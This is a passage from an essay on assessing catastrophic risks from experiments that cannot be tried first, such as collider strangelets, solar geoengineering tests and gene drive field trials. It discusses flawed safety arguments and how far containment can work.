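People who cannot run enough trials have to rely on calculation. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction around the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the view of Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Bethe later said he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute".

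Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report of 1946, a year after the first bomb test. For each temperature, they compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. Air is transparent, so this radiation escapes instead of keeping the reaction hot. Where they lacked data, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that every collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause a reaction. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. It worried them that the margin shrank as the temperature rose, although only bombs much larger than those under consideration could produce such heat. They concluded that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The report remained secret until 1973, so for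 27 years hardly anyone outside the weapons programme could check it.

A similar fear arose in 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up on Long Island. RHIC was built to smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, and some people feared that the collisions would produce *strangelets*, hypothetical clumps of matter that contain a third kind of quark besides the two in ordinary matter. If strangelets were more stable than ordinary matter and had a negative charge, one might attract atomic nuclei and convert them, until the whole Earth had become strange matter.

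The laboratory asked four physicists for a report. One of them, Frank Wilczek, had already publicly called the scenario implausible. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study, reports that the four considered a catastrophe "firmly excluded" on theoretical grounds and saw no reason for delay. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, also judged RHIC safe. The legal study points out that CERN might have gained from a delay at its American rival, which makes the verdict more persuasive. But CERN was also building a larger collider and could only lose from a general scare about colliders.

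Both groups relied heavily on cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. As *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains, cosmic rays have been striking the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, often with more energy than any accelerator can produce, and the Moon has survived. These collisions are in effect natural trials, and *n* is enormous. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) used the same argument to conclude that CERN's new Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was safe.

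However, a cosmic ray that hits the Moon sends its fragments flying on at great speed, whereas a head-on collision in an accelerator can leave slow fragments that have more time to react. The CERN physicists therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from those collisions, and newly forming stars would absorb them and explode. Stars explode rarely enough that the physicists could put a limit on the risk from RHIC. Ord and colleagues report this limit as two in a billion per year.

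Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, criticised the physicists for treating lightly the question of whether that is low enough. He gives the CERN group's main bound as two in a hundred million, which would match the other figure over ten years of running. Multiplied by the world's population at the time, this bound allows for an expected 120 deaths, and the most cautious bound in the American report allows for 60,000. These are upper limits, and the true risk may well be zero. But a laboratory would be unlikely to get permission for an experiment by proving that the expected number of deaths was no more than 120. Kent calculates that to match existing rules on radiation hazards, the risk would have to be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, even without counting future generations.

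### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated risk can be very small without being very reliable. Ord and colleagues point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster, *A* the case in which the argument is sound, and ¬*A* the case in which it has a flaw. The probability that matters is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) P(¬*A*)

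Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so readers estimate only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the reported risk and accounts for almost all the danger.

One in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance that a safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, although lives depend on it. The CERN group's argument about strangelets has around 30 steps, so even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step would give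 a total chance of error of about 0.3 per cent.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in calculation, in the model and in the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos predicted that a hydrogen bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction of lithium-7. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using physics that did not yet include radioactivity. The Los Alamos error is the most worrying here, because the same laboratory had ruled out igniting the atmosphere eight years earlier. Hansen and Tickner note that a 1975 reactor safety study put the chance of an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000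 per reactor-year, and that it left out human error.

The safety argument for RHIC had a flaw too. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety. Even if such disasters were common, anyone alive to consider the question would live on a planet that had escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

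This episode also suggests some caution in using the formula, because the argument was flawed and its conclusion still seems to have been right. The result depends on P(*X* | ¬*A*), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has a good value for it. They calculate that if society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, then this probability would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They consider it overly bold to assume so low a figure without further argument. That is probably too severe, because a flaw in a safety argument leaves people with what they believed before they read it, and there were few positive reasons to expect disaster from strangelets or black holes. A flaw would be much more alarming for a technology with a known way of doing harm,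 such as a self-spreading organism.

Reviewers can at least use the formula to see which further evidence would help. Once the first term is much smaller than the second, reducing it further barely changes the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the LHC would cause a black-hole disaster. Suppose there were one chance in ten thousand that the argument was flawed, and one chance in a billion of disaster if it was. The total would then be about 10⁻¹³, whether the reported figure was 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻⁴⁰.

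A second, independent argument helps much more. If two such arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Mangano and his co-author Steven Giddings used several arguments in their paper on the LHC. They first argued that microscopic black holes would evaporate. Any that did not would probably keep an electric charge. The Earth would have stopped charged black holes created by cosmic rays, so its survival would show that they are harmless. Even if both claims were wrong, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Such arguments are rarely fully independent, because the same people make them using the same physics.

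Reviewers can also deliberately look for flaws. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* calls for a devil's advocate because scientists normally ignore ideas with a 1 per cent chance of being right, but even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the Earth is at stake. Ord and colleagues propose a "red team" that tries to demonstrate the danger. Either would make the people who judge the proof somewhat more independent of those who want to go ahead.

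### How often the alarm is false

Putting the burden on proponents is expensive if most feared harms turn out not to exist. Collections of ignored warnings can't show how often that happens, so Hansen and Tickner looked for the opposite mistake. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases in which somebody had complained of needless regulation or a needless scare. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had taken action and later evidence showed, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist. Their list of verdicts adds up as follows:

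| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| The critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The 28 real risks include the destruction of the ozone layer, which made the list because a 1994 book had dismissed it as a scare. All four false alarms were American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture called for extra maize planting because it expected a crop disease to do as much damage as it had the year before. From 1977 the sweetener saccharin had to carry a cancer warning, after studies found bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism that caused it appears not to operate in humans. The other two were the swine flu campaign and the FDA's long reluctance to approve food irradiation.

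Hansen and Tickner conclude from finding four false alarms in 88 cases that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count is useful against people who recite long lists of supposed scares, but it does not support so broad a conclusion. It does not measure how often precaution goes wrong, because the sample consists of complaints, most of them from a few books, and nobody knows how many other precautions were needless. Only 32 of the cases have a clear answer about the risk itself, and four of those, or one in eight, were false alarms. Their definition also leaves out scares that did harm without any regulation, such as the drop in measles vaccination in Britain after a small study suggested a link with autism.

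The definition also puts the burden of proof on critics of regulation, who must show with high confidence that a risk was unreal before they can call a regulation needless. All 32 disputed cases therefore count against the critics, but they would count against regulators if regulators had to show that each risk was real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Mistakes under the medicine rule are also hard to detect, because a harmless product kept off the market never builds up the years of safe use that would prove the regulator wrong.

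False alarms also differ greatly in their consequences. Saccharin stayed on sale with a label. The swine flu campaign cost the federal government over 100 million dollars and led to more than 4,100 lawsuits. By mid-December 1976, officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, including six deaths, and the epidemic never came. This precaution was itself a deployment that could not be undone, because 40 million people had already been vaccinated. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others reasonably feared that distribution would then take too long, since in 1957 the flu had arrived before most of the vaccine was used.

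## Whether sunlight reflection can be tested without deploying it

Officials could have tried the swine flu vaccine on more volunteers before offering it to a whole country. Researchers cannot limit a test of stratospheric particles to volunteers, because winds carry them around the planet. They can release a little sulfur and watch what it turns into, but the main question is what a large amount would do to temperature and rain. Climate scientists disagree about whether anyone can answer that question without deploying the technology.

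### Why a visible test may already be deployment

In 2010 three climate scientists and a philosopher argued that nobody can test stratospheric particles without using them at full scale. Their first reason was that normal year-to-year variation in temperature and rainfall hides the effect of a small injection. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo put about 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by about 0.5°C the next year. The eruptions of Kasatochi in 2008 and Sarychev in 2009 each put in at most about 2 million tonnes, and nobody could find an effect on the climate.

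The four thought that experimenters would have to inject something like 5 million tonnes a year for a decade to produce a visible signal. In climate models, that amount also weakens the summer rains of Africa and Asia, on which more than two billion people rely for food and water. Limiting the experiment to the Arctic would not help much, because in the models the cooling spreads as far south as 30°N and still weakens the monsoons.

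Their second reason concerned droplet size. Sulfur released into clean air forms very small droplets. A continuing programme would spray into air that already contained droplets, and theory predicts that those droplets would grow larger than the ones volcanoes produce. Larger droplets cool less per tonne, so operators would need more sulfur. To observe this growth, researchers would first have to create a cloud of droplets, which would not stay in one place.

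The four added that such an experiment would be hard to stop, both because of termination shock and because the companies and workers involved would lobby to continue it. Dakota Gruener of Reflective and the climate scientist Daniele Visioni estimate that offsetting 1°C would take about 12 million tonnes a year, according to Antena 3's *Cum putem „umbri” Pământul ca să câștigăm timp în fața încălzirii globale*, a Romanian report of their article in the Guardian. At that rate, five million tonnes would offset about 0.4°C, roughly the most cooling that operators could end suddenly without dangerous warming, so it is a close call whether termination shock would make the experiment hard to stop.

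### What a decade of pulses could measure

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied that a smaller test could be informative if its operators switched the cooling on and off in a four-year cycle. Greenhouse warming does not follow that cycle, so researchers could look for the part of the climate's variation that does. Blackstock, Battisti and colleagues (2009), in *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies*, had already suggested this, although they thought any conclusive test would still need a substantial amount of particles for several years.

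To see how much such a test could reveal, MacMynowski and colleagues ran twelve simulations of 500 years each on a climate model from the UK Met Office. They dimmed the sun by up to 2 per cent, in cycles lasting from 2 to 64 years, and measured how temperature and rainfall responded. Let *u* be the strength of a test, in watts of sunlight removed per square metre of the Earth's surface, and *N* its length in years. Let *s* be the size of the response to one watt compared with natural variation. The standard error of the estimate, as a share of the response itself, is then

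σ = 1/(*s* · *u* · √*N*)

A test half as strong therefore takes four times as long. For comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. With the values of *s* from the simulations, a test of 1 watt would take roughly this long:

| Quantity to measure | *s* | Years until the error is half the response | Years until the error is a quarter of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
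| Global temperature | 0.83 | 6 | 23 |
| Rainfall over all land | 0.66 | 9 | 37 |
| Temperature over India | 0.33 | 37 | 147 |
| Rainfall over India | 0.27 | 55 | 219 |

The best-known result is for a weaker test of 0.4 watts, about a tenth of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, lasting one decade. It would show with 90 per cent confidence that the temperature response to a full doubling is at most 1.5°C larger than the measured value. A test that measured 2°C would therefore rule out only values above 3.5°C, and scientists already thought the response was very likely between 1 and 3°C. By the formula, the standard error would be about as large as the response. For Indian rainfall, a test this weak would have to run for more than 300 years to reduce the standard error to half the response.

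Pulses also affect rainfall differently from steady cooling. Land cools faster than the sea, and the monsoon depends on the temperature contrast between them. For the same change in global temperature, Indian rainfall in the model changes up to seven times as much under a two-year cycle as over the long term. A test with short pulses could therefore make the danger to the monsoon look much greater than it is. It would also miss slow changes, such as shifts in ocean circulation. A model can restore a dimmed sun at once, but real particles take time to clear. At the rate seen after eruptions, about 14 per cent are still aloft two years after the last flight.

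MacMynowski and colleagues set aside the question of how droplets grow, so they did not answer the second argument of 2010. They also accepted that their test could accurately be called "sub-scale deployment", so part of the dispute is about words. A test of 0.4 watts is well below full scale, but it isn't contained, because it would affect everyone on Earth. It is more satisfactory on reversibility. Even if operators held the forcing steady for decades, it would cool the model's planet by only about 0.24°C, and they could safely stop at any time. But the test would expose everyone to some risk, and people would learn little from it about their own region.

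### Local effects that stay hidden until 2100

Full deployment would not reveal everything quickly either. In *Best scale for detecting the effects of stratospheric sulphate aerosol geoengineering*, Lo, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2018) studied an injection of 5 million tonnes a year, the amount in the 2010 argument. They used one climate model's output in place of real observations and tested whether they could detect the cooling in it using other models. In most of their comparisons, they could detect the effect on average global temperature within ten years, but detecting it in areas smaller than a continent was harder.

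MacMartin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale for detecting the climate response to stratospheric aerosol geoengineering*, asked how soon people could distinguish a world cooled by particles from one equally warm because it had less greenhouse gas. In their scenario, particles hold warming at 1.5°C and offset 1.7°C by the end of the century. The difference in average global rainfall exceeds natural variation after 11 years. In 2100, though, the differences in temperature and rainfall are still smaller than natural variation in many places. The difference in rainfall minus evaporation, roughly the water left for rivers and soils, becomes as large as natural variation on only 30 per cent of the land.

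This result is partly reassuring, because an effect that nobody can detect for eighty years is small compared with the weather people already live with. But small effects can matter. If particles reduced a region's average rainfall by a fifth of its standard deviation, the usual measure of how much it varies from year to year, and yearly rainfall followed a bell curve, a drought that used to have a 5 per cent chance each year would have a chance of about 7.4 per cent, an increase of almost half. Detecting the drop in average rainfall would take some 68 years by the test for 95 per cent confidence that MacMynowski and colleagues used, so the region could have several bad harvests before anyone could show that the particles had made them more likely.

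Researchers could find out sooner which injection strategy had been used to cool the planet. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, trained a statistical program to distinguish five ways of injecting particles, for example at the equator or at 60 degrees north and south. All five aimed at the same global temperature. The program could tell them apart between 8 and 14 years after deployment began, with a peak accuracy of 87 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But it needed data from many regions, and its accuracy never exceeded 60 per cent with a single measurement from a single region. The study uses one climate model and three simulations of each strategy, so identification could take longer in the real world. A farmer seeking compensation would also need to know whether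 the particles had caused the drought on his land, which is much harder to determine.

### What models, eruptions and small releases can reveal

Most research relies on computer models because the real planet offers so little evidence before deployment. Modellers can simulate the same century many times with and without particles and average out the weather, which nobody can do outdoors. But their estimates of how much cooling a tonne of sulfur would produce still differ by about a factor of two. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, traces about 40 per cent of that difference to how droplets form and grow. If 1°C of cooling required between 8 and 16 million tonnes a year, the high end would put twice as much sulfur into the stratosphere as the low end, with correspondingly greater uncertainty about the ozone layer and air quality.

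Volcanic eruptions provide evidence on a global scale. After Pinatubo erupted, scientists measured cooling, ozone loss and much weaker rains in Asia. They can check whether a climate model reproduces these effects, and have good reason to distrust one that does not. But Pinatubo injected its sulfur in a single burst into fairly clean air, and the particles fell out before the climate had fully responded. An eruption therefore shows little about how droplets would grow in a cloud that people continually replenish. It may also exaggerate the effect on the monsoon because the pulse is so short.

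Small outdoor releases can help researchers study the droplets. According to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a 2026 briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, small experiments release between a kilogram and a tonne of material, and intermediate ones could release up to 1,000 tonnes. In *Mission-driven research for stratospheric aerosol geoengineering*, MacMartin and Kravitz (2019) thought that field experiments might eventually be needed to reduce some uncertainties. Reflective proposes to start with about 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide in total, less than a millionth of what 1°C of cooling would require each year. Gruener expects this first outdoor phase and its accompanying research to reduce the uncertainty about cooling per tonne by roughly 25 per cent.

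That estimate seems plausible, and it is modest, which is consistent with the 2010 argument. Aircraft can follow a small plume and measure how its droplets form and begin to grow, but not how droplets would behave in a permanent cloud that does not yet exist. A plume this small also has no detectable effect on rainfall.

In January, Reflective (2026) published a database of unresolved technical questions, sorted into the development of the particles, the response of the climate, the effects on other parts of the Earth system, and engineering. It ranks each question by how uncertain it is, how much it matters to a decision and how easily research could resolve it. It leaves questions about society, governance and international relations for later.

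### Research plans and restrictions in 2026

In September Reflective followed this with a roadmap of 45 research activities, modelled on clinical trials. The field is now in Phase 0, which uses models, laboratory work and existing observations. Phase 1 would add the 10-tonne releases, and Phase 2 would add a larger, sustained release to measure how winds spread the particles. Phase 3 would be "monitored cooling", a slow increase that operators could pause, adjust or reverse. Before Phases 2 and 3, independent people would have to decide whether projections had improved, whether any scenario would reduce climate risks, and whether the next phase would answer questions that still matter and could proceed responsibly. If any answer was no, researchers would repeat the work or the programme would stop.

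Gruener estimates that reaching an informed decision about Phase 3 would take at least ten years and $370 million. Without coordination, it would take about 20 years and almost $1.4 billion, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article that the campaign site NoGeoingegneria reproduces in Italian in *SEMPRE PIÙ UFFICIALE*.

The roadmap is much more careful than a plan to start cooling and see what happens. But neither outdoor phase would measure how the climate responds, so the decision to begin cooling would still rest on models. Doctors in a clinical trial compare treated patients with untreated ones, but there is no second Earth to leave untreated. If the cooling increased slowly, its effects would also be hard to detect at first. By the time it had become too strong to stop suddenly, the operators would probably still know very little about its effect on Indian rainfall. Monitoring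 could warn them about unexpected problems with the particles or the ozone layer, but many regional problems might become clear only after it was too late to stop quickly.

The British government opposes deployment but supports research, and its funding body ARIA is paying for five small outdoor experiments, according to POST. In May the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published a working paper that treats sunlight reflection as a last resort. Green's *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream* quotes the paper's conclusion that current science does not support the method as a viable response, because it does not address the root cause of climate change. No experiment could overcome that objection, since the particles do not remove carbon dioxide. Supporters of research mostly accept this and propose using the particles in addition to emissions cuts.

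Parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity have what IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) calls a de facto moratorium on large-scale use, but it does not explicitly forbid small commercial experiments. The European Union is also preparing in case someone ignores such limits. Its plans include a €35 million tender for research on how to detect an intervention, trace its origin and assess its effects, according to Mathur's *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (2026).

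Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli start-up, is the company most likely to test those limits. It has raised $75 million and hopes to sell its system to governments, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Instead of sulfur, it wants to use silica particles, some with a core of calcium carbonate, the main mineral in eggshells. Último Segundo's *Empresa quer resfriar a Terra usando casca de ovo* (2026) reports the company's claim that a million tonnes a year would cool the planet by about 0.5°C for $10 billion.

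In March IO+ reported that Stardust planned its first outdoor experiments for as early as April. In September La Capital's *Una empresa ofrece salvar al planeta del calentamiento global* reported that the company had done only laboratory tests. Its six technical papers were still awaiting peer review that month, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Start-up chce ochłodzić Ziemię*. David Keith, one of the scientists who defended the possibility of testing in 2011, told CNN that the company was greatly exaggerating when it expressed confidence that its particles were less risky than sulfur. There is good reason to demand more evidence for engineered particles than for sulfur, because natural trials such as Pinatubo offer much less guidance on them.

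In December the website Lawfare published *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026), by Matthew Waxman, Robert Yahav, Amyad Spector and Doron Kushnir. They present engineered particles as a way to help build the measurement tools that any decision would need. Spector co-founded Stardust, which develops both engineered particles and monitoring technology, and so has a financial interest in the proposal. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, because better measurement would also help opponents of the technology.

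### Whether research informs the choice or makes it

Gruener and Visioni argue that research is a safeguard because open, careful studies could expose dangers early and make it harder for irresponsible proposals to win support. Gruener adds that the roadmap will have succeeded if it shows that the method is a bad idea.

The opponents include hundreds of academics who have signed a call for an international non-use agreement. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that the call includes an end to public funding for research, and *MIT Technology Review* reports that it also includes a ban on outdoor experiments. The signatories argue that no institution could govern such a powerful technology fairly across the world. One of the organisers, Aarti Gupta of Wageningen University, says that the main questions are not technical. Measuring droplets will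 not determine who should set the planet's temperature, or what a country that loses its rains can do about it.

Gupta is right that research cannot settle those questions, but it can change how difficult they are. Governments would have less to quarrel over if the particles only slightly affected regional rainfall, while large and uneven effects would strengthen the case for a ban. But small tests are least able to provide this kind of evidence. The Oxford physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert told CNN that small tests do not reveal how the whole planet responds, and La Capital reports his view that people would find out only by going ahead.

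Small-scale research can therefore justify rejecting the method more easily than it can justify using it. No result from releasing 10 tonnes of sulfur could show that the monsoon would be safe. But a release of that size might show that droplets form in a way that makes cooling far less efficient than expected, or a laboratory might find that a new particle destroys too much ozone. Governments could then abandon the idea without ever cooling the planet, which is a reason to do the research, provided that somebody will act on a bad result. It is less clear who would, and contributors to POST's briefing worried that no dedicated, binding international framework governs even the research.

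Opponents fear that the momentum of research will keep it going despite bad results, and the evidence for this is mixed. Harvard's SCoPEx project, which explored the science of stratospheric particles, was cancelled and did not lead to deployment. But more money and people are entering the field. Funding from 2007 to 2025 totaled about $340 million, an average of $18 million a year, but commercial and philanthropic funders alone provided more than $60 million in 2025. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. Momentum probably depends a good deal on who pays. A company that has promised governments a working product has much more to lose from a disappointing result than a university, which can publish the result and move on to another subject.

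A ban on all research could also work against its supporters, because a non-use agreement is hard to enforce if nobody can detect a violation. Petchetti and Visioni cite a study in which researchers could tell within about two years at which of seven latitudes a country had injected particles without coordinating with others. Satellites tracked Pinatubo's particles directly, so similar instruments should reveal a large programme sooner than its effect on temperature would. Opponents of deployment therefore need some of the same measurements and models as its supporters, but nobody has to release sulfur to obtain them.

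## Gene drives and mirror bacteria

A field trial of a self-spreading gene drive may already amount to deploying it. A test of stratospheric particles has to be large to show an effect on the climate, but a gene drive test can start with a handful of animals and grow by itself, because nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit the drive and pass it on wherever they mate. Researchers decide how many animals to release, but they don't decide how many will carry the drive ten generations later.

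### How few animals can start an invasion

Some biologists hoped evolution would prevent this. When a drive cuts a chromosome, the cell sometimes mends the break without copying the drive, leaving a small mutation. The drive no longer recognises that spot, so the chromosome is resistant. If the drive weakens its carriers, resistant chromosomes should eventually displace it, and some articles implied that resistance could serve as a safeguard in experiments. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) tested this with mathematical models in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*.

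Let *P* be the probability that a cut ends with a new copy of the drive, and *f* the fertility of a carrier compared with a wild animal. While the drive is rare, the number of copies grows in each generation by a factor of about

*f*(1 + *P*)

and the drive tends to spread if this is above 1. Suppose carriers have 90 per cent of normal fertility and half the cuts produce a copy. The factor is then 1.35, which gives twenty times as many copies after ten generations. Even if only 15 per cent of cuts produce a copy, the factor is slightly above 1, and the drives that laboratories had reported by 2018 mostly managed between 37 and 99 per cent. Resistance does little to stop this early growth, because it becomes common only after the drive has cut many of the population's chromosomes.

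A few released animals may all die before they breed, but the chance of that falls quickly as more are released. If each animal's line had a 60 per cent chance of dying out, all ten lines from a release of ten would die out only 0.6 per cent of the time. In simulated populations of 500 animals, with the same 90 per cent fertility and 50 per cent copying, releasing ten carriers made an invasion almost certain. After a release of fifteen, the drive peaked at about 35 per cent of chromosomes on average before resistance reduced it. The population kept the resistant mutations that the drive had created, so it did not return to its original state. Chance matters more with mosquitoes, since a few of them leave many surviving offspring and most leave none. By Noble and colleagues' formula, releasing about 33 *Anopheles gambiae*, a major malaria mosquito in Africa, would be equivalent to releasing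 ten of the simulated animals.

Geographic isolation may not contain a gene drive. Noble and colleagues also simulated five separate populations in which, on average, one animal moved from one population to another every two generations. When they released fifteen carriers into one population, a moderately efficient drive was virtually certain to invade at least one of the others. They warned that a drive tested on a seemingly isolated island could still spread across borders. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, raise the same concern about New Zealand, which wants to eliminate its rats, stoats and possums by 2050. Possums are pests there but native to Australia, where a few stowaways carrying the drive could cause an ecological disaster.

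The simulations cover only drives that alter a population. A drive designed to shrink a population might wipe out its carriers before any of them reached another population. Noble and colleagues advise against relying on this, because an earlier model of such a drive predicted a similar total number of carriers. They also doubt that most laboratory drives would do ecological harm, and worry more that an unauthorised spread would turn the public against a tool that could save millions of lives. Researchers who want to call a trial contained have to show that almost no carriers can leave, because a small release is not a safeguard by itself.

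### What cage trials can show

The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) recommends testing in stages. GeneConvene's *What is the WHO recommended phased testing pathway for genetically modified mosquitoes?* describes four phases. The first consists of laboratory studies and tests in small indoor cages. The second uses large outdoor cages or geographical isolation to keep the insects from leaving, and later phases move to open release. Each phase is a modest step beyond the last for an ordinary modified mosquito, but nobody may be able to control a self-spreading drive once it has moved from a cage to an isolated village.

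The best-studied candidate comes from Imperial College London and targets *doublesex*, a gene that female mosquitoes need to develop normally. Females with two copies of the drive are sterile and cannot bite, while males remain fertile and pass it on. After resistance defeated an earlier drive, the team chose *doublesex* because part of the gene hardly varies in nature, which suggests that most mutations there would disable the gene rather than produce a working version that resists the drive. In *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (2018), Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues put 150 males with one copy of the drive into each of two small cages with 450 wild-type mosquitoes. One population stopped producing eggs in the eighth generation and the other in the twelfth.

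In a small cage, a mosquito hardly has to search for food or a mate. For *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages* (2021), Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues therefore used six indoor cages in Italy, each taller than a person and stocked with an estimated 570 adults of mixed ages. They dimmed the lights gradually to imitate dusk, when males swarm to mate. They added the drive to four cages and left two alone. All four populations given the drive died out 245 to 311 days later, while the other two kept laying eggs.

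In the large-cage trial, egg numbers did not clearly fall until the drive was on more than 90 per cent of chromosomes. Anyone running a field trial would therefore have to keep testing the insects' genes, because mosquito counts would barely change until the drive had nearly finished spreading.

Imperial College has also built drives that destroy the X chromosome while males make sperm, which leaves mostly sons. In small cages, one drive that started on 2.5 per cent of chromosomes produced an all-male population within 10 to 14 generations. *Sex distorter male drive for resistance-resilient population control* (Grilli, Vertsimakha and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that also makes the few remaining daughters sterile. With fewer fertile females, a resistant mutation has fewer chances to reach the next generation.

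No cage trial of a *doublesex* drive has found a mutation that restored the gene, but the cages held far fewer mosquitoes than live in the wild in Africa. At most about 125,000 mosquitoes passed through the four large cages between the release and the collapse. If none of them developed working resistance, the rate of resistance could still be as high as one in 42,000, using the rule of dividing three by the number of trials. At that rate, a wild population of ten million could contain about 240 resistant mosquitoes, which would go on breeding while the others died out. In a model of a very large population, Grilli and colleagues find that the number of females falls after the release of each kind of drive and later recovers as resistance evolves. Kyrou and colleagues also decline to call their drive resistance-proof.

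The cages also held no predators such as bats or spiders, and the researchers reared the larvae in trays, so the larvae did not compete for food as they would in a puddle. More cage trials would give better estimates of how fast the drive spreads, but they would not show which animals go hungry when the mosquito disappears or which insect takes its place.

### Drives that fade out, stay local or block another drive

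Several teams have designed drives that are easier to stop. *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito* (Strampelli, Willis et al., 2025) describes one that makes every female carrier sterile, so only males can pass it on. Repeated releases eliminated caged populations. Once the releases stop, the drive should fade, because daughters who inherit it cannot reproduce. *Global Governing Bodies* mentions another temporary design, the *daisy-chain* drive, which consists of several parts that each help the next one to spread. Nothing helps the first part, so it gradually disappears, and each later part then loses the help it needs to spread.

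Another approach is to build a drive that spreads only where its frequency exceeds a threshold. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020) assess several such designs in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*. If the threshold were 30 per cent, the drive would die out in the next district if only a few carriers flew there. Operators might also remove it from the original district by releasing enough wild mosquitoes to push it below the threshold.

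The protective gene can also outlast the drive that spread it. In *A Single Genetic Tweak Stops Mosquitoes from Spreading Malaria*, Roberts reports on a "phantom" drive from the University of California, San Diego, and Johns Hopkins University that replaces one version of a mosquito gene with another and can then disappear. The replacement version already occurs in nature and almost completely blocks the malaria parasite.

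Other proposals are meant to counter a drive that is already in the wild. *Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions* describes mosquitoes with a gene that disables the drive's cutting tool. In medium-sized cages, these mosquitoes held back the *doublesex* drive. Researchers have also proposed an overwriting drive, which would cut the first drive and copy itself into its place.

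| Method | What should disappear | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Drive that fades out | The drive, some time after the last release | Any ecological change that happened in the meantime |
| Drive with a threshold | The drive, if operators release enough wild mosquitoes | The same, plus the effects of a second large release |
| "Phantom" drive | The drive | The protective version of the gene, as intended |
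| Anti-drive | The first drive's ability to spread | The blocking gene, and perhaps disabled copies of the first drive |
| Overwriting drive | The first drive | A second drive that may be just as hard to recall |

None of these methods restores the original population gene for gene. That may not matter if the goal is only to have a mosquito that plays the same part in its ecosystem. A drive that fades out could achieve that goal if wild mosquitoes move back in from nearby. An anti-drive is less reliable because it has to spread through the same population as the first drive, somebody has to notice the problem early, and it is useless once the population has died out.

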